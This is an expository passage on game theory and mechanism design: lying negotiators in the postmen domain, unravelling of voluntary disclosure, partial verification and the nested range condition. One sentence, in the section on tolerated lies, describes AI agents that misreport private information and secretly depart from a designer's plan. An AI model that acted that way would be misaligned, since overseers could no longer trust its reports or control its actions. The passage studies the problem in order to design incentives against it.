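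The lie benefits agent 1 because a lower chance of making the big trip saves it one unit of walking, while the secret trip adds only 0.6 units on average. An agent with less than an even chance of making the big trip would need the secret trip too often for the lie to help.

Costs on a star are modular, so the counterexample applies to all three classes. The three marked entries in the table hold for an agent whose list costs no more than its partner's, but not in general. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's broader theorem is that, if costs are concave, no lie or combination of lies benefits the liar under all-or-nothing deals. This theorem needs the same condition wherever hidden tasks are involved, but its claim about invented tasks holds as stated.

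### A decoy that needs little information

The agent with more work also has a default decoy lie that may help it and can't harm it, even if it knows nothing else about its partner's list. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof covers all subadditive costs, not only the postmen's. The lie helps only if decoys can raise the joint cost *c* without changing the agent's own cost *a*, which is impossible when costs are concave.

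It therefore matters whether a domain is concave, and this is easy to misjudge. Zlotkin and Rosenschein class database queries as concave, which is true if there is only one way to derive each result, but often there are several. Suppose program 1 wants the women who earn over $50,000, program 2 wants everyone who earns over $50,000, and both want a list of the company's offices. Each filter counts as one operation, and so does the list.

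Working alone, program 1 would need three operations and program 2 would need two. Three are enough for both, because the program that does the work can filter by pay first and then by sex. If both programs declare honestly, program 1 does all the work with probability 2/3. It therefore performs two operations on average, a gain of 1 over working alone.

Now program 1 also requests the records of all women, which it doesn't need. On its own, it would still need three operations to meet its declared requests, because it could filter by sex first. The joint work rises to four operations, since one run now has to produce full lists of both women and high earners. Program 1's chance of doing the work falls to 5/8. It actually performs three operations when it is chosen, so its expected work is 1.875 operations, 1.125 fewer than it would do alone.

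The request for all women is a decoy of the same kind as the letter for H.

### Mixed deals and the conjecture of 1989

The star with six addresses is a counterexample to the 1989 conjecture about mixed deals. An agent that hides a letter there can raise its gain from 4 to 4.5, or to about 4.17 if the rules sometimes pick the all-or-nothing deal.

The size of the gain depends on which deals the rules choose from. Under every mixed deal that maximizes the product there, the liar's declared tasks cost it an expected 5, and delivering the hidden letter separately costs 2. Its true gain is therefore

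10 − 5 − 2 × (the chance that its bundle doesn't include the hidden address).

The agent does better by lying if this chance is below 1/2. Across all possible splits of the six addresses, 22 deals maximize the product. If all 22 were equally likely, the liar would gain about 3.83 on average, less than by being honest. Lying therefore helps only if the rules favor the deals that give the liar more.

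This problem doesn't arise on the map with two addresses at distances 1 and 2, where both agents have letters for both. If agent 1 hides its letter for the nearer address, only two mixed deals maximize the product. One sends agent 1 to the nearer address for certain, for a true gain of 4. The other is all-or-nothing, for a true gain of about 2.67. If the rules choose between them with equal probability, agent 1 gains 3.33 on average, compared with 3 if it is honest. The conjecture therefore fails even when the rules treat all the best deals alike.

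Decoys under mixed deals raise the same issue. Zlotkin and Rosenschein infer that decoys can benefit the liar because an all-or-nothing deal is always among the best mixed deals. But on the ring with the shortcut, once agent 1 has declared a letter for H, another deal is also among the best. In that deal, one agent goes only to H and the other goes around the ring, with a 0.7 chance that agent 1 gets the ring. Agent 1 then gains 1.1. If the two deals are equally likely to be chosen, its expected gain is about 1.41, less than the 1.5 it gets by being honest.

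Moving H along the shortcut, to a point 1.5 from the post office and 0.5 from D, makes the separate trip to H wasteful. That leaves only the all-or-nothing deal, and the decoy raises agent 1's gain from 1.5 to 1.625. The table's entry for decoys under mixed deals is therefore correct, but it does not hold for every decoy that works under an all-or-nothing deal.

### More than two agents

In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* (1998), Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended the analysis to any number of agents and obtained the same 27 entries. In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent chosen from the whole group now does everything, and the rules still divide the saving equally. An agent can still use the default decoy if its own list takes more work than the average of the others' lists.

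In one of their examples, three agents share a ring like the one above, and a decoy raises one agent's gain from 2.33 to about 2.63. In another, a hidden letter on a star raises the liar's gain from 6.67 to about 6.96 when the rules call for a random choice among six mixed deals.

Their theorem about hidden tasks under all-or-nothing deals also needs a condition. Suppose a third agent joins the five-address star and has letters for the same two addresses as agent 2. Agent 1 then gains 2.67 if it is honest and 3.2 if it hides one of the shared letters.

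A larger group also creates a problem that doesn't involve lying. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have letters for the same addresses on a star and would each walk 8 alone, while agent 3 has a letter for a different address and would walk 6. Agents 1 and 2 can save 8 by themselves, and including agent 3 saves nothing more. An equal division would still give agent 3 a third of the saving, leaving agents 1 and 2 with 5.33 between them, so they would do better to make their own deal.

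Yagodnick and Rosenschein therefore also study a division based on the *Shapley value*, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. In this example, agents 1 and 2 would get 4 each and agent 3 would get nothing. Yagodnick and Rosenschein show that under this rule no subgroup gains by leaving if costs are concave.

If costs are merely subadditive, there may be no way to divide them that keeps all the agents in the group. In the paper's example, each of three agents would walk a distance of 4 alone. Any two can save 3 by working together, but all three together save only 4. Each pair would need at least 3 of the savings to stay, which requires a total of at least 4.5.

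Decoys can still help the liar under the Shapley rule when costs aren't concave, but with three or more agents the liar needs to know more. On the ring, a decoy at H lowers agent 1's expected walk from 2.83 to 2.72, but adding a second decoy at F raises it to 2.98, which is worse than honesty. Whether a decoy helps depends on the cost of each subgroup's work, and Yagodnick and Rosenschein find pairs of similar-looking maps where the same kind of lie helps on one and hurts on the other. They offer no simple rule like the one for equal division. This gives a cautious agent some reason not to lie, but it doesn't guarantee that lying won't help.

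### What this route costs

To get these results, agents have to accept a lottery over who does all the work. Each agent must not mind the risk, must be able to do everyone's tasks alone, and must actually do them if it loses. They also need a lottery that nobody can rig. Yagodnick and Rosenschein describe a procedure by Zlotkin and Rosenschein for choosing a random order of agents. Each agent picks an order, encrypts it and broadcasts the result. It releases its key only after receiving everyone else's message, and the agents then combine all the orders into one. The agents don't have to prove anything about their payoffs, but they rely on evidence that nobody changed its choice after seeing the others.

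The agents must also agree on what every list would cost. A postman can lie about which letters it has, but in this model it can't claim that walking a mile is harder for it than for its partner. This rules out the kind of private information in the sale, where only the buyer knew what the good was worth to it. If the cost function is private, the theorems don't apply.

Even a known cost function has to belong to the right class for the deal to make honesty pay. One new road can close a loop and make a decoy profitable, and dropping the return to the post office can remove subadditivity. In their 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine companies meeting to set standards for their negotiating programs. One designer wants quick agreements, another wants protection against manipulation and a third wants a high average payoff. The designers would have to know how costs combine to tell whether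 a proposed rule protected against manipulation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also warn that a rule that works for independent tasks may fail where one agent's actions can interfere with another's goals.

The guarantees are also weaker than the one in the telephone auction, where a carrier's honest bid was best whatever its rivals did. Here honesty is a best reply only to an honest partner. These theorems don't show that an agent should be truthful if it expects its partner to hide letters or add decoys.

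## Withholding proof and how silence is read

A buyer that values a good at 10 can't prove that it values the good at only 4, but it can decline to give any evidence, and someone then has to decide what price it pays. Economists showed in the early 1980s that, under certain conditions, a buyer gains nothing by staying silent because the other side assumes the worst. They mostly wrote about sellers who know the quality of their own products, but the argument also applies to buyers.

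Suppose the good is worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller's cost of 2 is public. The buyer first chooses whether to prove its exact value, at no cost, or stay silent. It can't prove anything false. An arbiter then sets the price midway between the seller's cost and the value it expects the buyer to place on the good, and the buyer accepts the price or walks away. A 4-buyer is one that values the good at 4. A 2-buyer never gains from a deal, but assume it prefers trading at a price of 2 to not trading.

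### How unravelling works

If no buyer proved anything, the arbiter would expect a value of 6 and set a price of 4. A buyer with a value of 4 could get a price of 3 by proving it, and a buyer with a value of 2 could get a price of 2, so both would prove their values. This changes which buyers stay silent, so the arbiter has to revise its estimate.

| Buyers still silent | Value the arbiter expects | Price for a silent buyer | Buyers that now prefer to prove |
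| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 8, 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | none |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. At the end of it, a silent buyer pays 6, the same price a 10-buyer would pay if it proved its value. The 10-buyer therefore gains 4 by staying silent, the same as it would by being honest, even though disclosure is voluntary. In the original sale, it could gain 7 by claiming that the good was worth 4.

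Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie on the label but can leave it blank or write "at least six". Customers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". They take a blank label to mean that the box is empty. In Grossman's model, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because even a monopolist reveals everything.

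Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result without going through the steps. Applied to the sale, his proof starts with a buyer never letting the arbiter overestimate its value, because it could prove the true figure and pay less. An arbiter that reasons correctly is right on average, so if it never overestimates, it can't underestimate either. Therefore, no buyer pays less than it would if it proved its value.

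The arbiter must also be willing to act on what it learns. Milgrom describes another equilibrium, in which the customer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. An arbiter that charged 4 regardless of the evidence would likewise give a 10-buyer no reason to worry about staying silent. Milgrom rules out this kind of equilibrium by requiring the customer to respond to each report in its own best interest. An arbiter bound by rules that a designer fixed in advance might not respond that way.

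### The kind of evidence that is needed

The resale contract in the original sale proved that the good was worth at least 10 to the buyer, but this kind of evidence doesn't start the unravelling here. A 4-buyer would gain nothing by proving only that the good is worth at least 4 to it, because every buyer with a higher value could prove the same thing. The apple seller can use "at least" because it wants to prove a high number, whereas a buyer wants to prove a low value and so needs evidence of an upper limit. A firm offer from another supplier to sell the same good for 4 would be enough, since a buyer with that offer has no reason to pay anyone more than 4.

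The evidence must also be hard to fake. If any buyer could write its own offer from another supplier, every buyer would produce one for 2, so the arbiter would learn nothing from them and would go back to expecting a value of 6. The postman who writes a decoy letter when asked for it is also faking evidence.

Verification can come after the deal. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a seller's claims for free after the sale, and that the seller backs them with a warranty. Customers treat a claim without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing. A buyer could make a similar commitment by claiming a value of 4 and promising the seller half of any resale proceeds above 4. A buyer with a true value of 10 who made this claim would pay 3 at first and another 3 after reselling, for a total of 6, the honest price. Under the postmen's rules, a lie discovered after the negotiation went unpunished.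 A promise like this removes the gain from such a lie, but only if the buyer resells the good where the seller can see it.

Sometimes nobody can check a claim, but everyone can see an event that depends on it. Grossman's example is a car whose construction is hard to judge but whose breakdowns are obvious. Suppose a machine is worth 10 to a customer if it works and 4 if it breaks down. A seller can charge 10 and promise to pay back 6 after a breakdown, so the customer gets 10 in value however unreliable the machine is. Suppose another seller charges 9 without a warranty. If fewer than one in six of its machines broke down, it would earn more by charging 10 with the warranty. The customer can infer that at least one in six break down, so a machine is worth no more than 9 on average and the customer has no reason to buy it. Grossman shows more generally that with risk-averse customers, a monopolist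 does best to offer the full warranty whatever the quality of its product.

### When there may be nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on the arbiter knowing that the buyer has proof. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. In one of his explanations, investors can't tell whether a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

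In the sale, let each buyer hold proof of its value with probability 1/2, whatever the value is. Nobody can prove that it has no proof. Buyers with proof of 2, 4 or 6 still show it, while 8-buyers and 10-buyers keep quiet. The silent buyers therefore include half of those at 2, 4 and 6 and all of those at 8 and 10. Their average value is

(½·2 + ½·4 + ½·6 + 8 + 10) / (½ + ½ + ½ + 1 + 1) = 24/3.5 ≈ 6.86,

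and the price for a silent buyer is about 4.43. An 8-buyer would pay 5 if it proved its value, so it does better to stay silent. A 6-buyer would pay 4, so it shows its proof if it can.

| Value to the buyer | Gain with proof | Gain without proof | Gain if all buyers had proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 (no deal) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 (no deal) | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.57 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.57 (stays silent) | 3.57 | 3 |
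| 10 | 5.57 (stays silent) | 5.57 | 4 |

A buyer with a value of 10 gains 1.57 more than it would if everyone had proof, about half of what it gained by claiming a value of 4 in the original sale. But an honest buyer with a value of 4 and no proof refuses a price of 4.43, so it and the seller lose a deal that would have gained them 2 in total.

The arbiter here averages over all silent buyers, including those that will refuse its price. If it left those out, the price would rise to 5.25 and an 8-buyer would show its proof. A 10-buyer would still gain 0.75 by staying silent, and a 4-buyer without proof would still have no deal.

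The benefit of staying silent shrinks gradually as more buyers have proof. If the probability that a buyer has proof is 5/6 or lower, 8-buyers stay silent. At 9/10 they show their proof, the arbiter expects a silent buyer's value to be about 8.57, and a silent buyer pays about 5.29. A 10-buyer still gains 0.71 by staying silent. This gain disappears only when the arbiter is certain that every buyer has proof.

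A buyer therefore cares what the arbiter believes about the evidence. Rappoport (2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who questions potential jurors and wants those who will be least skeptical about his evidence. How skeptical they are depends partly on what evidence they think is available to him. In the sale, a 10-buyer would rather face an arbiter that thinks half of all buyers have proof than one that thinks nine in ten do.

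The withholding may still come to light. In Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors may learn bad news independently. A manager may then release information showing that things are not as bad as they fear, which reveals that the manager had been withholding it. Similarly, suppose the arbiter hears from a third party that the good is worth at least 8 to a silent buyer. The arbiter would then expect a value of 9 and charge 5.5, so a buyer who could prove a value of 8 would do so to get a price of 5. A heavy fine for late evidence could backfire, because the buyer could avoid the fine by staying silent.

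### The hidden letter as a withheld proof

On the loop of eight roads, agent 1 declared its letter for F and hid the one for B. Like the arbiter, agent 2 doesn't know whether agent 1 has another letter to show. Milgrom acknowledges that his result relies on an extreme form of verification. In his model, the customer can check both the salesman's data and the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a postman who declares one letter can't prove that its sack contains no others.

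The postman's silence is also harder to notice. It is obvious when a buyer offers no proof, but agent 1 has declared a letter and can hand it over, so its declaration looks exactly like that of an honest agent whose only letter is for F. Agent 2 could allow for the chance of a hidden letter and insist on better terms, but an honest agent with a single letter would then get worse terms because of a letter it doesn't have, which would put it in the same position as the 4-buyer without proof.

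If the post office stamped and counted the letters, as in the earlier variation, agent 2 could treat a missing letter as skeptically as the arbiter treats a silent buyer.

### When several agents have something to prove

The seller's cost may also be private. Suppose it is 2, 4 or 6, and both agents simultaneously either prove their figures or stay silent. The arbiter assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 10 and a silent seller has a cost of 2. If the buyer's value is actually 8 and the seller's cost is 4, the price is 6 when both prove their figures. It rises to 7 if only the buyer stays silent and falls to 5 if only the seller does, so neither gains by withholding proof.

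*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) studies when this happens in games where each player has private information and can make public announcements, backed by evidence, before the game begins. The paper characterizes the games that have an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything and, if a player deviates, the others conclude that the player is of one particular type. For one class of games, such an equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. Applications include voting after deliberation and persuasion about several qualities at once.

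The others can discourage silence in this way only if there is a type that no silent player would benefit from being mistaken for. In the sale, that type is the 10-buyer, because every buyer wants to appear to have a lower value than that. Some games have no such type. Suppose a company plans to open a shop in one of three towns, and a rival will advertise in whichever town it expects the company to choose. The company wants the rival to guess wrong. Whichever town the rival takes silence to indicate, a company planning to open in either of the other two would benefit from staying silent. If the company stays silent whatever its plan, the rival can only guess, and it is right a third of the time instead of always.

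A milder version of this problem can arise in bargaining when an agent has two audiences. A young company may want its suppliers to believe that it places little value on their goods, and its investors to believe that it can make a lot of money from those goods. If a proof shown to one audience also reaches the other, the arbiter can't tell from the company's silence which impression the company is protecting.

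### Readers who are not suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in laboratory experiments. Senders could disclose or withhold private information, and receivers acted on what they learned. The experimenters also asked both groups about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favorable information but withheld unfavorable information, so the unravelling was incomplete.

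How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. This suggests that senders had not simply overlooked the argument for disclosure. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback. The experiment suggests that disclosure depends largely on the audience, since a sender that expects lenient treatment has good reason to withhold bad news.

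A lenient arbiter would have a similar effect in the sale, even if every buyer had proof. Suppose it assumed every silent buyer had the average value of 6 and charged them 4. A buyer who valued the good at 8 would gain 4 instead of 3 by staying silent, and one who valued it at 10 would gain 6 instead of 4. If the arbiter later learned what the good had been worth to silent buyers, it would see that 6 was too low. Without that feedback, it could keep making the same mistake.

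A second interested party might help. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed, including about what the parties want. Otherwise, they find that competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

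The sale shows why opposed interests matter. Suppose the seller also has proof of the buyer's value, and the arbiter still naively assumes the value is 6 when no one offers proof. The buyer proves any value below 6 to lower the price, and the seller proves any value above 6 to raise it. If neither proves anything, the value is 6, so the naive arbiter gets every price right. But this works only because the seller has evidence about the buyer's payoffs. If those payoffs were truly private, only the buyer could prove what it was withholding.

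### True claims that are too costly to prove

An agent may also refuse to prove a true claim that would improve its terms. Dye calls information *proprietary* if releasing it could change a company's future earnings, not counting what the company pays its senior managers. A manager has a reason to withhold such information, since competitors may use it.

Suppose a 4-buyer's proof is a contract to resell the good to a particular customer for 4. Showing the contract would lower the price to 3 and gain the buyer 1. It would also reveal the customer to the seller, who could approach them directly next time. If the buyer expects 3 from future business with the customer and sees an even chance of losing it, showing the contract costs 1.5 on average. That is more than the gain of 1, so the buyer does better to keep the contract private and give up the deal.

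If 4-buyers never show their proof, 8-buyers and 10-buyers can stay silent too, and the arbiter can't tell them apart. The average value of the silent buyers is then about 7.33 and the price is about 4.67, so a 10-buyer gains 5.33 instead of 4. Something similar could happen if producing proof were even slightly burdensome, because a 2-buyer gains nothing from a deal and would no longer bother to prove its value. The arbiter could prevent this by leaving silent buyers that would refuse its price out of the average, which would bring the price for silence back up to 6. The 4-buyer with the sensitive contract would still have no deal.

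In other cases, proving a claim makes it untrue. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 10. The first state has a secret weapon that gives it a 70% chance of winning, but only 50% if the second state knows about the weapon and can prepare for it. The second state, unaware of the weapon, puts the first state's chance at 40%.

The second state expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will concede at most 50. The first state expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a surprise attack, so it refuses. If it reveals the weapon, each side has an even chance of winning and expects 40 from a war, and they split the territory equally. The first state then gets 50, less than the 60 it expects from a surprise attack, so it keeps the weapon secret and attacks. Both states would do better with a 70–30 division than with a surprise attack. But the first state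 can justify a share of 70 only by showing the weapon, which lowers its chance of winning from 70% to 50%.

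## When an agent can prove only part of the truth

In the disclosure examples, the arbiter estimated a buyer's value from the evidence the buyer had shown, then set a price. A *designer* instead announces in advance the rules for treating every claim and piece of evidence, and keeps to them even if it would later prefer different terms. What a designer can achieve depends on which types of agent can pass for which others.

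A smaller version of the sale illustrates most of this. The good is worth either 4 or 10 to the buyer, the seller's cost of 2 is publicly known, and the designer wants to split the gain equally. A buyer who values the good at 4 should therefore pay 3, and one who values it at 10 should pay 6.

### Who can pass for whom

Let *M*(*t*) be the set of types that an agent of type *t* can claim to be without the evidence contradicting the claim. An agent can always claim its own type. If nobody can prove anything, *M*(*t*) contains every type, and if everyone has to prove everything, it contains only *t*.

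Partial proof is between no proof and full proof. Suppose only a 10-buyer holds a contract to resell the good for 10, and the rules require that contract for a claim of 10. A 10-buyer can withhold the contract and claim 4, so *M*(10) = {4, 10}. A 4-buyer has no contract, so *M*(4) = {4}.

When agents can claim anything, designers rely on the *revelation principle*. As Whitmeyer explains in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026), a designer loses nothing by replacing any simultaneous-move game with one in which agents report their private information and the rules determine the outcome from those reports. Suppose a buyer can claim a value of 4 or 10 without proof, and a buyer whose true value is 10 claims 4 and pays 3. The designer could instead ask for the true value and charge 3 whatever the answer, so that this buyer can be honest and still pay 3. The designer earns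 no more this way, but can look for the best rule among only those that make honesty optimal.

A game can have several equilibria, and the honest version is sure to reproduce only the one the designer intended. Whitmeyer proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes the agents will play her favorite equilibrium.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle is valid if an agent's possible reports depend on its type. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, restate their answer, the *nested range condition*. For any two types *s* and *t*,

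if *s* ∈ *M*(*t*), then *M*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*t*).

The condition is that if one agent can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The principle holds in general if and only if this condition is met.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose that type *s* does best under some rule by reporting *r*. An honest version of the rule would give a report of *s* the outcome that a report of *r* used to get. If another type *t* can pass for *s*, the condition implies that it can also pass for *r*, so it could already get that outcome under the old rule. The honest version gives *t* its best outcome from the old rule for reporting truthfully, so *t* gains nothing by claiming to be *s*. Without the condition, claiming to be *s* may get *t* an outcome that it couldn't reach before.

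### A lie that the best rule tolerates

Suppose a customer pays a supplement to suppliers with high costs. Suppliers of types 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 4, 5 and 6. Through its choice of accounting methods, a supplier can overstate its cost by 1 without an auditor objecting, but not by 2, and no supplier can claim more than 6. Type 1 can therefore pass for type 2, and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3, which violates the nested range condition.

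The outcome is *a* without the supplement and *b* with it. Every supplier prefers *b*. The designer wants *a* for type 1 and *b* for types 2 and 3.

| Supplier | Possible reports | Result if reports of 2 and 3 earn *b* | Result if only a report of 3 earns *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 1 or 2 | *b*, by reporting 2 | *a* |
| Type 2 | 2 or 3 | *b* | *b*, by reporting 3 |
| Type 3 | 3 | *b* | *b* |

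A rule that relies on honest reports has to give *b* to anyone who reports 2, so type 1 reports 2 and collects the supplement. If only a report of 3 earns *b*, every supplier gets what the designer wants, but type 2 has to lie. In effect, the designer sets the threshold one unit too high because it expects suppliers to overstate their costs by one unit.

The designer needs type 2 to lie by claiming to be type 3. If a stricter auditor blocked that lie but still let type 1 claim to be type 2, type 2 could report only 2. Type 1 could then copy everything type 2 did, and no rule could separate them. Any violation of the nested range condition includes three types related as in this example, so the same construction shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

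Such a rule has drawbacks. A type 2 supplier that refuses to overstate its cost loses the supplement. The designer also has to know exactly how much each type can overstate its cost, because a type 1 supplier that could overstate by 2 would get the supplement too.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the best rule is also NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. This is true even with two outcomes and agents that all have the same preferences, as in the supplier example.

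Whether type 2 is lying depends partly on how the model describes its report. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) traces the failure of the principle to a restriction in Green and Laffont's model that agents can communicate nothing beyond the evidence itself. If a supplier could send a message along with its accounts, type 2 could say "my cost is 5" and hand over accounts showing 6, and the rule could pay the supplement to anyone with such accounts. Type 1 has no such accounts, so it would gain nothing by sending the same message.

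Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz treat showing evidence as an action, separate from what the agent reports, which restores a version of the revelation principle. The designer asks each agent for its type and then recommends which evidence to show. The rules must make it worthwhile for the agent to report its type honestly and follow the recommendation. The supplier's accounts are as inflated as before, but it no longer has to misstate its type. Accounts showing 6 prove only that the cost is at least 5, since both type 2 and type 3 can produce them.

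*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that report private information and then take actions the designer can't observe. The result accounts for agents that both lie in their reports and secretly depart from the plan. Because the actions remain hidden, a designer who knows an agent's type perfectly may still have to give it a reason to follow the plan.

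### Asking for everything an agent can show

Now suppose each supplier can submit as many sets of accounts as it can support, instead of only one. Type 1 can submit accounts showing 4 and 5, type 2 can submit accounts showing 5 and 6, and type 3 can submit only accounts showing 6. Only type 2 can submit both 5 and 6, so the designer can pay the supplement for that pair as well as for 6 alone, and type 2 no longer has to imitate type 3 to receive it.

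Bull and Watson call evidence *normal* if every type has a *maximal* piece of evidence that does the work of all the others. In symbols, let *E*(*t*) be the evidence that type *t* can show. Evidence is normal if each *E*(*t*) contains some *e* such that, for any type *s*,

if *e* ∈ *E*(*s*), then *E*(*t*) ⊆ *E*(*s*).

Anyone who can copy type *t*'s maximal evidence can therefore copy anything else *t* could show. A simple way to satisfy the condition is to let agents present any combination of their documents, so that the full set is the maximal evidence.

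Bull and Watson show that, under normal evidence, the designer can achieve any achievable outcome with a rule under which every agent reports honestly and shows its maximal evidence. Suppose type 2 gets the supplement under some other rule by showing only part of its evidence. The designer could instead ask for all of it and give the same supplement. Anyone who can meet the new demand could also have met the old one, so the change gives no one a new reason to pose as type 2.

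However, a designer who asks for everything may not get it. Type 2 can still hold back the accounts showing 5, submit only those showing 6, and pass for type 3. This does no harm as long as both types get the same supplement. If the designer wanted to pay type 3 more, type 2 would pass for type 3 to get the extra money, and no rule could stop it without also penalizing the real type 3.

Limits on time or space can keep evidence from being normal. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies a setting where the true state of the world restricts what the participants can do, and the revelation principle can fail there. Bull and Watson show that the order of moves can matter too. In their example, the state is X, Y or Z, and two parties know which. The designer wants the second party to pay the first party 1 in states X and Z but nothing in Y. The second party has to present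 exactly one document. In X it has only document Q, in Z only document R, and in Y it can present either.

When the state is Y, the second party can refute a claim of X with R and a claim of Z with Q. But if both parties move at the same time, the second has to choose one document without knowing which claim it will have to refute. If the first party claims X while the second claims Y and shows Q, the designer can't tell which of them is lying. The problem disappears if the first party has to make its claim before the second chooses a document. It would also disappear if the second party could show both documents, and Bull and Watson prove that with normal evidence the designer never needs a particular order of moves.

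### Receipts that bound a cost from one side

Even when evidence is normal, an agent may be unable to prove what matters. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of playing the piano. A pianist can prove the ability by playing a piece, but someone who can't play has no way to prove it, because a pianist could make the same random noises. A rule that punishes people for failing to play also punishes those who can't.

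Receipts have the same limitation. A seller that spent 5 on supplies can show receipts for 5, or for any part of that, but it can't prove that there are no other receipts. Requiring receipts that can't be forged stops the seller from overstating its cost, but not from understating it. The requirement therefore helps when the customer reimburses costs, since the seller then wants its cost to look high. If the customer instead reserves a contract for low-cost sellers, the seller can hide some of its receipts.

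The stamped letters in the delivery problem work like receipts, since an agent can hide them but can't invent them. The nested range condition holds here because anyone who can hide some letters can also hide more. Tolerating a lie therefore can't help the designer in this case, although it did with the suppliers.

The buyer's resale contract is also evidence on the wrong side. Suppose the designer insists on prices of 3 and 6. If a claim of 4 always leads to a sale, a 10-buyer gains 7 by claiming 4 and only 4 by being honest. The designer can remove the temptation by letting a claim of 4 lead to a sale only with probability *q*. The 10-buyer is then honest if

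4 ≥ 7*q*,

so *q* can be at most 4/7. The designer has to turn away 4-buyers with probability at least 3/7, although each sale would have gained the two sides 2 in total. The average loss is 6/7, or about 0.86, for each 4-buyer.

The calculation would be the same without the resale contract, because the contract only prevents a 4-buyer from claiming 10, and a 4-buyer doesn't want to pay 6 for something worth 4 to it. Suppose instead that 4-buyers have a firm offer of the same good for 4 from another supplier, that 10-buyers don't, and that the rules require anyone claiming 4 to show this offer. A 10-buyer then can't claim 4, so *q* can be 1 and no sale is lost.

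In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) find more generally that partial proof may let a buyer and seller trade efficiently where they otherwise couldn't, if the designer can also order compensating payments.

### When the other side knows the truth

Evidence that bounds a value from the wrong side can still be useful if somebody else already knows the value. Ben-Porath and Lipman study cases in which every agent knows the true state but the designer doesn't. In one of their examples, a judge wants to set compensation equal to the damage suffered. Whatever the damage was, the plaintiff wants more and the defendant wants to pay less. Without evidence, each would therefore behave the same way in every case, and the judge would learn nothing from them.

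Their mechanism for two parties can be applied to the sale. Suppose the seller knows whether the good is worth 4 or 10 to the buyer but can't prove it. A 10-buyer has the resale contract and a 4-buyer has no evidence at all. The buyer claims a value, and the seller either accepts the claim or challenges it. A challenge doesn't change the price, which depends only on the claim. It does give the buyer a chance to show the contract, and then it leads to the following payments, on top of the price:

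| Buyer's claim | Response to the challenge | Payment by the buyer | Effect on the seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Shows the contract | 4 | loses 4 |
| 10 | Shows nothing | 4.1 | gains 4 |
| 4 | Shows the contract | 4 | gains 4 |
| 4 | Shows nothing | 4.1 | loses 4 |

Suppose a 10-buyer claims 4 and the seller challenges. The buyer has already lost 4, but it can save 0.1 by showing the contract, so it proves that its own claim was false. The seller expects this and challenges, because it will gain 4. The buyer ends up with 7 − 4 = 3, less than the 4 it would have gained by being honest, so it doesn't lie. A real 4-buyer has no contract to show, so the seller would lose 4 by challenging its claim of 4. The seller therefore accepts the claim, and the price is 3.

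The 4-buyer doesn't have to prove anything, and no sale is lost. The penalty only has to exceed 3, the most either side could gain from a change in the price, and nobody pays it if both sides reason correctly. But this works only if the seller knows the buyer's value, which the original sale ruled out. Also, if the seller wrongly challenged an honest 4-buyer, the buyer would pay 4.1 over a deal that gained it only 1.

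The mechanism also withstands some forgery. A 4-buyer could save 0.1 by responding to a challenge with a forged contract, so it wouldn't forge one if doing so cost more than that. The designer can make the saving as small as it likes, so any positive cost of forgery is enough. A decoy letter written on demand had to cost more than 4/7 to deter the lie, because that forgery secured the full benefit of lying rather than a saving of only 0.1. If forging were free, the mechanism would fail, because a 4-buyer would produce a contract too and the seller would profit from challenging honest claims.

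Ben-Porath and Lipman derive a general condition called *measurability*, which requires the designer to want the same outcome in any two states where each agent has the same evidence. This condition is necessary when the agents' preferences don't depend on the state, because the agents then face the same game in both states.

If the designer can impose payments, the condition is also sufficient, whatever the agents' preferences. With two agents, the penalties may have to be large, and there must be a limit to how much any agent cares about the outcome. With at least three agents and normal evidence, arbitrarily small payments are enough, although the mechanism is more artificial. In both cases every equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, so the designer doesn't have to hope that the agents play the best one. Whitmeyer shows that a designer who relies on the revelation principle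 does have to hope for this.

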